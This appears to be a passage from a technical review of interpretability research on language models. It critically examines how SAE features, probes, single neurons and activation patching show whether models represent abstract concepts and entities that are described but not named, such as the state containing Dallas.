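Only the feature for internal states has a description that matches its dimension well. The food feature may track sensory ratings only because people associate food with taste and smell, in which case it encodes a concrete category. Even so, it contains information that the model's answers lack. When the 4B model was asked to rate words on the sensory dimensions, its ratings had a slightly negative average correlation with people's ratings.

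Chlapanis and colleagues then fixed one feature at a time at a high value while the 4B model listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and the internal-state feature raised the share of internal-state properties by 9.4 points. The sensory and movement features each raised the sensorimotor share by about 5 points. The researchers treat this steering only as a check that the features relate to their categories, because it overrides the model's normal activations. Steering with unrelated features would show how much of each increase was specific to the chosen feature.

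### Ambition without the word "ambition"

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognises an abstract concept in a passage that never names it, which ratings of single words can't show. The concepts tested were ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. The researchers treat a concept as a set of features that determine what belongs to it, so they began by defining each one. They define ambition, for example, as a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage. They then labelled examples independently and revised a definition when their labels relied on something it had left out.

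They then built pairs of passages that differ in whether the concept is present:

1. They took 30,000 short passages about people from old books, to use as templates for sentence structure.
2. GPT-4o wrote two new passages for each template it used, one with the concept and one without. Both had the same type of setting, such as sport or politics.
3. A second prompt labelled every passage again, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels still differed. On passages that people had labelled, this classifier was right 92% to 98% of the time.
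4. They removed any pair that named the concept or used a close synonym. For ambition, this excluded all forms of "ambition" and "aspire".

In one pair, Jake says "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah says "I need the followers to see this". Both passages are about social media followers, but only Jake's shows ambition.

Abdelwahab and colleagues trained linear probes on seven models' hidden states at the last token of each passage. They also compressed each hidden state to a few numbers, using the directions along which the template passages varied most. The table shows the accuracy in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B. Chance accuracy is 50%.

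| Concept | 20 numbers | 80 numbers | All 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 74% | 80% | 91% |
| Investigation | 61% | 79% | 90% |
| Democracy | 72% | 80% | 96% |
| Envy | 74% | 87% | 95% |

A probe with 20 inputs can't memorise much, so the hidden states must carry useful information about these concepts. Each input is a weighted sum of all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, so it doesn't correspond to a single neuron.

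As a further check, the researchers trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take as a sign that the probes weren't learning the concepts themselves. This test is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, because a probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on real labels whether or not it had memorised its training data.

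Another of their results suggests that vocabulary explains much of the accuracy. A probe for ambition reached 87% when they averaged the word vectors in layer 0, before the model uses any context. This average ignores word order, so the probe can rely only on which words occur. Removing "ambition" and "aspire" evidently left plenty of other clues, perhaps including "aim", "reach" and "milestone". Some clues may come from how the data was made, since GPT-4o received different instructions for passages with and without the concept.

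The researchers also applied the probes to 50 stories per concept, each 32 sentences long. Only two sentences in each story, the links between paragraphs, contained the concept. On average, the probe's output rose above 0.5 during those two sentences and fell below it in the rest. Probes that used the average of all the hidden states up to that point did not show this pattern. Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do more than register vocabulary.

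That conclusion doesn't follow, because averaging over a long story would hide a change in any single sentence, whether it involved the concept or only its vocabulary. A better comparison would average the layer 0 word vectors of the current sentence alone. The researchers also used the stories to choose the best layer for each concept, so the pattern might be less clear in new stories. In Llama-3-8B, the chosen layers ranged from layer 7 for democracy to layer 31 for investigation.

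### Telling a concept from its vocabulary and topic

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that is active on passages about democracy. It might respond to democracy itself, to words like "vote" and "democratic", or to politics in general. Most passages about democracy would activate all three kinds of neuron, so the test has to include less typical ones:

| Passage | Concept neuron | Vocabulary neuron | Topic neuron |
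|---|---|---|---|
| The children raised their hands, and the game with the most hands won. | active | inactive | inactive |
| She bought her boots at a shop called Democratic Shoes. | inactive | active | inactive |
| The king dismissed his ministers without asking anyone. | inactive | inactive | active |

The passages that Abdelwahab and colleagues used, like the first row, avoid the concept's name. The second row does the reverse, adding the concept's vocabulary without the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ran this second kind of test on SAE features that seemed to encode reasoning, by inserting words associated with those features into non-reasoning text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became at least slightly more active. A feature could respond to both reasoning and its vocabulary,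 so a small increase doesn't rule out that the feature encodes the concept. But the results mean that activity on reasoning text is poor evidence of this by itself.

Paraphrases and translations change the words but keep the meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and paraphrases of each. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so the script can change while the words stay the same.

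Karne compared the sets of SAE features active at the end of two sentences in Gemma 3 27B, measuring overlap as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. The overlap averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, compared with 0.13 for an unrelated Russian sentence. Some features therefore seem to depend on meaning more than on particular words.

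Karne then took features that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic descriptions referred to content. In layer 53, they failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence this often:

| Version | Feature inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 34.6% |

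Features were included only if they responded to English and Russian, which exaggerates the contrast with Serbian but can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts. One feature described as "political leaders" did not respond to a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu in Cyrillic, and another described as "diseases and conditions" did not respond to a sentence in Latin script. Karne read the features at the end of each sentence rather than at a mention, so they may reflect what the sentence is about, even though both descriptions sound like kinds of entity.

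A feature can also be active in many languages without encoding a concept. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that were active in at least four of six languages just before a model gave its answer. Several responded to full stops and colons where the reasoning ended, and one responded to the verb that introduced the answer, such as "is" or "ist". Translation leaves a text's punctuation and layout much the same, so testing whether a feature encodes a concept requires unrelated passages with a similar form.

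### Single neurons and word meanings

Very little of this evidence concerns single neurons. Chlapanis and colleagues studied SAE features, as did Karne. The sycophancy features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet were also SAE features. Abdelwahab and colleagues probed whole hidden states. The study of concept neurons in Llama 2 ranked individual neurons, but for categories such as companies and landmarks rather than abstract concepts.

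*TopoLM* (2024) describes a language model whose units have positions in space. Units that respond more to nouns and units that respond more to verbs formed clear clusters for concrete words but hardly any for abstract ones. This result concerns parts of speech and the arrangement of units, so it doesn't show whether any unit encodes a particular abstract concept.

A direct test on neurons comes from Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, who asked whether MLP neurons respond to words or to their meanings. They did not single out abstract concepts, but their method would suit a word like "justice", which can mean fairness or a judge. They recorded neurons at 407 words with several meanings, in nine models, and compared four kinds of sentence pair:

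| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "justice" (fairness) twice | "justice" (fairness) and "justice" (judge) |
| Different word | "justice" and "fairness" | "justice" and an unrelated word |

For each kind of pair, they measured the similarity $M$ between the two patterns of neuron activations. Writing W for the same word and S for the same meaning, with a bar for "different", their ratio is

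$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{W\bar{S}} - M_{\bar{W}S}}{M_{WS} - M_{\bar{W}\bar{S}}}$$

The ratio was positive in all nine models, which means that sharing a word makes the patterns more alike than sharing a meaning does. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so meaning matters more in later layers, but still less than the word.

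Ait Hou and Hwa also scored each neuron by how well it separates two meanings of a word. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are its average activations for the two meanings and $\sigma$ is the typical spread, the score is

$$\frac{|\mu_A-\mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

Fewer than 1% of neurons scored above 2, the threshold for counting a neuron as selective for one meaning of a word. The score is the difference between a neuron's average activations for two meanings, divided by the spread of its activations. For example, suppose a neuron has a spread of 0.8 and an average activation of 3.0 when "justice" means fairness. If its average is 2.8 when the word means a judge, it scores 0.25 and responds mainly to the word itself. If its average for a judge is 1.0, it scores 2.5 and counts as selective for the fairness meaning.

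These few neurons affected the model's predictions mainly for the meaning they were selective for. For 53 words in GPT-2, the researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Replacing neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on the others. Replacing neurons selective for the other meaning had a weaker effect, raising perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowering it by 0.10 on the others. Replacing neurons that did not distinguish the meanings changed perplexity by less than 0.2 for either meaning.

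A neuron that passes this test may still not encode an abstract concept. It could respond to only one use of one word, such as "justice" in the sense of fairness, and be inactive for "fairness" itself. It could also respond to courtroom vocabulary that often occurs near that use. The sentence pairs that express the same meaning in different words address the first possibility, but Ait Hou and Hwa used them to compare whole patterns of activation, not to select individual neurons.

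## Descriptions that do not name the entity

A text can refer to something without naming it. "The state containing Dallas" refers to Texas, and a model has to work this out before it can predict the state's capital. If a neuron responds to "Texas" but not to this description, it may encode the word more than the place.

| Description | What it refers to | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|
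| the state containing Dallas | one individual that the model may know by name | two-step recall, using hidden states and features |
| a tool for driving in nails | a kind of object | finding the word for a description, using hidden states |
| the suspect | a person the text does not identify | nothing in the studies below |

ACE would mark "the suspect" as a nominal mention of a person. The studies below mostly check whether a model's internal state contains the right name, which can't work when the person's name isn't available to either the reader or the model.

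### Activation patching step by step

Much of the evidence comes from activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt to another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Oakland is", and save the hidden state at "Oakland" in one layer.
2. Run it on a second prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the same layer, replace the hidden state at "Dallas" with the saved one.
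3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the probability of "Sacramento".
4. Repeat with a control, such as the hidden state at "Boston" from a third prompt.

The result is usually a difference in log-probability:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{patched}) - \log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{control})$$

If "Sacramento" has a probability of 0.40 after the Oakland patch and 0.002 after the Boston patch, the gain is the natural logarithm of 200, or about 5.3 nats. A gain of one nat means the probability is about 2.7 times as high.

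The effect of a patch depends heavily on the layer. A patch before the first layer only swaps one word for another, so the answer should change whether or not the model represents California at that point. A patch in a middle layer also transfers information the model has computed about Oakland. In a very late layer, the patch may do nothing because the model has already copied the relevant information from "Dallas" to the last token.

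Researchers can patch a single neuron, but most of the studies below patch whole hidden states, which can show that the model has identified an entity from a description but not which neurons were involved.

### The performer of "Imagine"

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model could complete this by first identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother. They found substantial evidence for the first step. The model's internal recall of Wonder was stronger when the prompt mentioned him indirectly than when it mentioned someone else. They found only moderate evidence, on average, that the model then used this to find the answer, though for some relations both steps appeared in over 80% of prompts. Larger models did better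 on the first step but not on the second.

Later that year, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layer in which the unnamed entity first appears. They built 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the unnamed entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed queries that the model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since the model would not need the full description to answer them.

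The researchers read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a form of patching in which the model puts its own hidden state into words. They first saved the state at "Imagine". A second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ends with "x", and they replaced the state at "x" with the saved one. The model then continued the text. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted him as present in the saved state.

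The table shows the results for queries that the models answered correctly. The answer column refers to the last token of the prompt.

| Model (number of layers) | Unnamed entity found | First layer, on average | Answer found | First layer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
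| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

In every model, the unnamed entity appeared earlier than the answer, as expected if the model works in two steps. Blocking attention from "Imagine" to the last token in windows of seven layers often changed the output. This test and two others showed information passing between the two tokens in 71% to 97% of cases.

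The percentages for the unnamed entity are harder to interpret. Biran and colleagues copied each state into every layer of the second prompt and generated three continuations for each copy. For a 32-layer model that makes about 3,000 attempts per query, and a query counted as a success if one attempt succeeded. The song title might also lead to John Lennon without "the performer of". The filter doesn't rule this out, because it tests whether a shortened query leads to Yoko Ono, not whether "Imagine" by itself leads to Lennon. A useful control would be to read the state at "Imagine" in a sentence about the song's length.

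*Hopping Too Late* offers an explanation of why models fail on queries when they can recall both facts separately. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the information about his wife. The researchers tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that more layers could process it. For 32% to 66% of the failed queries, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. These figures are an upper limit, since nobody would know in advance which pair to use.

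The kind of entity also seems to matter. According to *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), the best models succeeded in over 80% of cases when the unnamed entity was a country, but in fewer than 10% when it was a year. OntoNotes has a class for countries and one for years, so belonging to a standard class doesn't make an entity easy to recall from a description.

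### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features from a transcoder that spans all the layers, calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others, and then grouped related features by hand.

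In the resulting graph, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. A shortcut also leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general, and the model answered with other state capitals instead. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

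The most direct test was to replace the Texas features with features for California. The researchers identified a group of California features using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". Some of the other replacements were not US states, and these needed stronger activation to change the output.

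This shows that the Texas features affect the answer even though the prompt never mentions Texas. It is less clear whether the description activates them. The word "Dallas" might activate them in any sentence, just as "Imagine" might activate features for John Lennon. Measuring the Texas features in "The mayor of Dallas is" would help test this, because that sentence doesn't ask about a state. The example was also chosen from the successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

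A medical example from the same work is less open to this objection. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asks which other symptom to check. The model suggests visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt never names preeclampsia, but it activates several features for the condition, including one that normally responds most strongly to the word "preeclampsia".

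No single symptom identifies preeclampsia, so a simple association with one word is unlikely to explain the result. Pregnancy contributed most to activating the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Suppressing these features led the model to suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. This is good evidence that a description can activate some of the same features as the name. Few-NERD has a class for diseases, but the prompt contains no disease name for an annotator to label.

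### Reading full names with the Entity Lens

Patchscopes uses a handwritten prompt to turn a hidden state into words. The Entity Lens, introduced by Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, instead uses a single vector, trained for each layer, that prompts the model to write out an entity's name. It feeds the model the hidden state at the last token of a mention, as if it were a word, followed by the trained vector. The model itself stays unchanged.

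They trained and tested the vectors on names from CoNLL-2003, without using the dataset's entity classes. Without the original sentence, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. Success depended more on how often a name occurs in a large training corpus than on how many tokens it has. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, reached 93% when it also had the sentence, because it could copy the name from there.

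To check that this wasn't a general ability to recall recent words, they trained new vectors to reproduce random three-token sequences from the same text. Phi-2 got only 9% of these right without the sentence and 19% with it. Its hidden states therefore seem to represent names, unlike arbitrary strings, as units.

Exact matching is a strict test, and some of the errors are more informative than the score:

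| Name in the text | Name the model wrote | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | older and newer names of one city |
| Major | John Major | shorter and longer names of one person |
| Alba Berlin | Berlin | a basketball club and its city |
| Wenchang | Changsha | two different Chinese cities |

"Yangon" counts as an error, although it is the newer name for Rangoon and so identifies the right city. A garbled copy of "Rangoon" would be unlikely to match the newer name exactly, even though the two look alike, so the hidden state probably carried something about the city beyond the spelling in the text. "Berlin" is a mistake about the kind of entity, similar to the case where Madrid shares its top neuron with a football club.

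Morand and colleagues also applied the Entity Lens to every token of "The City of Lights iconic landmark". These are some of the readings from Phi-2:

| Layer | At "Lights" | At "landmark" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | City of Lights | iconic landmark |
| 11 | Paris, the City of Light | iconic landmark |
| 21 | City of Lights | landmark |
| 26 | Paris | landmark |
| 32 | Paris | Eiffel Tower |

The model clearly connects "City of Lights" with Paris, but the phrase is a nickname, which MUC-6 would label as a location, just like "the Big Apple". "Landmark" is a better example of a description, but "Eiffel Tower" appears for it only in the last layer. That layer mainly serves to predict the next word, so "Eiffel Tower" could be a prediction of what comes next rather than the model's representation of what "landmark" refers to.

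In another example, "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the lens gives "Mandelbrot" for "the latter". This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model could copy the name from the sentence. It also gave "Mandelbrot" for the word vectors of "meet" and the comma, so the name may have been its default. Changing "latter" to "former" would be a simple check.

Morand and colleagues report a result that bears on the doubts about Dallas and "Imagine". They trained a linear map on 50 examples to convert a landmark's hidden state into its country's. On new landmarks that the model knew, the converted state yielded exactly the right country 74% of the time. So a landmark's hidden state contains enough information to identify its country, even when the text includes no request for it. The same may be true of a city and the US state it is in.

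### From a description to a word

The studies described so far concern individual entities, apart from the preeclampsia example. To study kinds of object, researchers use the reverse-dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and gives the word for it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) showed models a few descriptions with their words, then a new description of a concrete noun. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) explains that starting from a description helps because a word such as "bat" is ambiguous, while differently worded descriptions can lead to the same concept.

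A correct answer doesn't show when the model first represents the concept. The model could form a state much like the one for "hammer" while processing a description of driving in nails, or it could select the word only just before answering.

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested this directly with 200 concrete nouns and three small models: Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. Each noun had a newly written description and a paraphrase, and 177 also had a definition from WordNet, a lexical database. This gave nine combinations of model and description type. The work is a single-author preprint from November 2026. AI agents wrote the descriptions, ran the experiments and drafted the text, while the author set the question and chose the methods.

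The first test compares two hidden states. One comes from a prompt that gives the description and ends with "called", just before the name would appear. The other comes from the end of "This object is called hammer", without the description. The noun competes with ten control names of similar familiarity and length, and the 11 names are ranked by how similar their states are to the state after the description. (The similarity measure corrects for states that are close to almost everything.) The score is 1 if the right name comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. With random ranking, the average would be

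$$\frac{1}{11}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{11}\right)\approx 0.2745$$

The second test uses a version of Patchscopes. It inserts the state from the description into another prompt and ranks the same 11 names by the probability of their first token. The table gives the average score in the best layer, as a range over the three types of description:

| Model | Similarity | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
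| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.729–0.760 | 0.287–0.290 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.879–0.903 | 0.341–0.351 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.874–0.909 | 0.298–0.300 |
| chance | 0.2745 | 0.2745 |

With shuffled names, the best layer's score almost never exceeded 0.33, so choosing the best layer can't explain the similarity scores. When Cárdenas Piepereit removed the directions in the hidden state most closely tied to the name's first token and its word vectors, the top scores fell by less than 0.02, so they don't depend only on the model being about to write the name. Halfway through the model's layers, however, the scores for the newly written descriptions were only 0.36 to 0.42.

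The control names were not chosen for similar meaning, so the high scores could come from information about the category alone. If the ten competitors of "hammer" are mostly foods, animals and furniture, a state that encodes only "tool" would rank "hammer" first.

Patchscopes stayed near chance in this study, although Biran and colleagues used it to identify the unnamed entity in 41% to 78% of cases. They tested larger models and counted a case as a success if any one of thousands of attempts worked, while this study tried one insertion per layer and averaged the ranks.

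### Patching a description into an empty prompt

The patching experiments address the problem of similar meanings. The receiving prompt is a request for the name of "this object", with no useful description. Cárdenas Piepereit copied states from the real description into this prompt and measured the gain in log-probability for the right name. One control copied states from descriptions of five other objects, and a stricter control used a single object with a similar meaning. Further controls used random vectors and, for Qwen, a version of the model with random weights.

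One way of copying replaced only the state at "called". The other filled the receiving description with repetitions of "thing" and replaced the states at all of these tokens. The gains below, in nats, are for the newly written descriptions. Depth is the share of the model's layers that come before the patch takes effect.

| Model | Depth | All tokens, against other objects | All tokens, against a similar object | "called" only, against other objects | "called" only, against a similar object |
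|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 50% | 7.54 | 1.34 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 75% | 1.99 | 0.64 | 4.58 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50% | 13.82 | 3.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 75% | 3.93 | 0.85 | 5.73 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 50% | 16.61 | 3.86 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75% | 1.11 | 0.03 | 13.11 | 4.28 |

The large gains from copying all tokens at half depth are unsurprising because, as Cárdenas Piepereit points out, copying all tokens nearly amounts to copying the description itself. The comparison with a similar object is more informative. At half depth it still shows gains of 1.34 to 3.86 nats, which means the right name is about 4 to 47 times as likely as after a patch from the similar object.

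Copying only the last token, "called", has almost no effect at half depth but works well at three-quarters depth, where copying the description's tokens works much less well than at half depth. This suggests that information about the object stays mostly at the description's tokens until past the middle of the model and then moves to the last token.

It may also explain an odd result for Phi-3-mini. At 75% depth, copying the description's tokens was no better than copying those of a similar object (0.03 nats). Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that the state may by then represent the category more than the object. But at the same depth the state at "called" favoured the right object by 4.28 nats, so the details of the object were still present. The last token's state may already have contained most of the information it would take from the description.

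The study counted name information as present if patching and the similarity test both succeeded in nearby layers, no deeper than 75% of the way through the model. All nine combinations met this rule. The result depends a good deal on the choice of measure, because Patchscopes did not contribute to it and patching "called" had a weak effect at half depth.

For some nouns, a model couldn't produce the name but could pick the right description from four. Cárdenas Piepereit matched these with nouns the model had named, and tested whether a description and its paraphrase led to similar states. In Phi-3-mini, the unnamed nouns scored about the same as the named ones (0.867 against 0.833, on the same 0 to 1 scale). In SmolLM2-1.7B they scored lower (0.777 against 0.933), although this difference did not hold in every check. Qwen had too few usable pairs to draw a conclusion. Patching gains against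 other objects were lower for the unnamed nouns in all three models, so the states contained some information about these names, but less than for the named nouns.

### Whether a description activates the name's neurons

None of this shows that a description reaches the same MLP neurons as the name. Yona and colleagues ran the closest test on neurons, but they varied only the form of the name, using aliases, acronyms, misspellings and translations. Their published list of neurons would make a test with descriptions fairly easy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neurons for Texas and Dallas are numbers 4501 and 3153 in layer 3, and both passed the ablation test.

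A researcher could record the Texas neuron's activation at every token of several phrases and compare it with these predictions:

| Phrase | Neuron for Texas | Neuron for the word "Texas" | Neuron for anything Texan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | active | active | active |
| the state containing Dallas | active | inactive | active |
| the largest US state after Alaska | active | inactive | active |
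| the mayor of Dallas | inactive | inactive | active |
| the state containing Oakland | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The description that mentions Alaska contains no Texan name, so a simple association with Dallas couldn't activate the neuron. The phrase about the mayor tests for that association. The researcher should also confirm that the model can name the state from each description, because otherwise an inactive neuron might only mean that the model didn't know the answer.

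The Texas neuron may well stay inactive for descriptions. Neurons in the same layer can't use each other's output, so the Dallas neuron can't activate the Texas neuron. Only earlier layers or attention in layer 3 can do that. Biran and colleagues first found the unnamed entity around layers 5 to 12 on average in most of their models. If Qwen2.5-7B is similar, it identifies Texas from the description only after layer 3.

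The model might then use other neurons, in later layers, for entities it has to infer from a description. To find them, the researcher could rank all neurons by how consistently they respond to different descriptions of Texas, and check which of them also respond to the name. The researcher could also test whether the Texas neuron responds once the model has identified the state, by copying a later hidden state back into layer 2, as Biran and colleagues did to repair failed queries.

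Ablation would then test whether the model relies on the neuron. The researcher could reverse the Texas neuron while the model answers "What is the capital of Texas?" and "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". If only the first answer gets worse, the model retrieves the facts about Texas some other way when given the description. If both get worse, the model relies on the neuron whether the text names Texas or describes it.

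The same design would work for kinds of object, using the descriptions from *Before the Word* instead of those for Texas. For "the suspect", there is no individual neuron to look for, so a researcher could take a neuron that responds to many people's names and measure its response to nominal mentions from ACE and to phrases such as "the suspect package", where "suspect" doesn't refer to a person.
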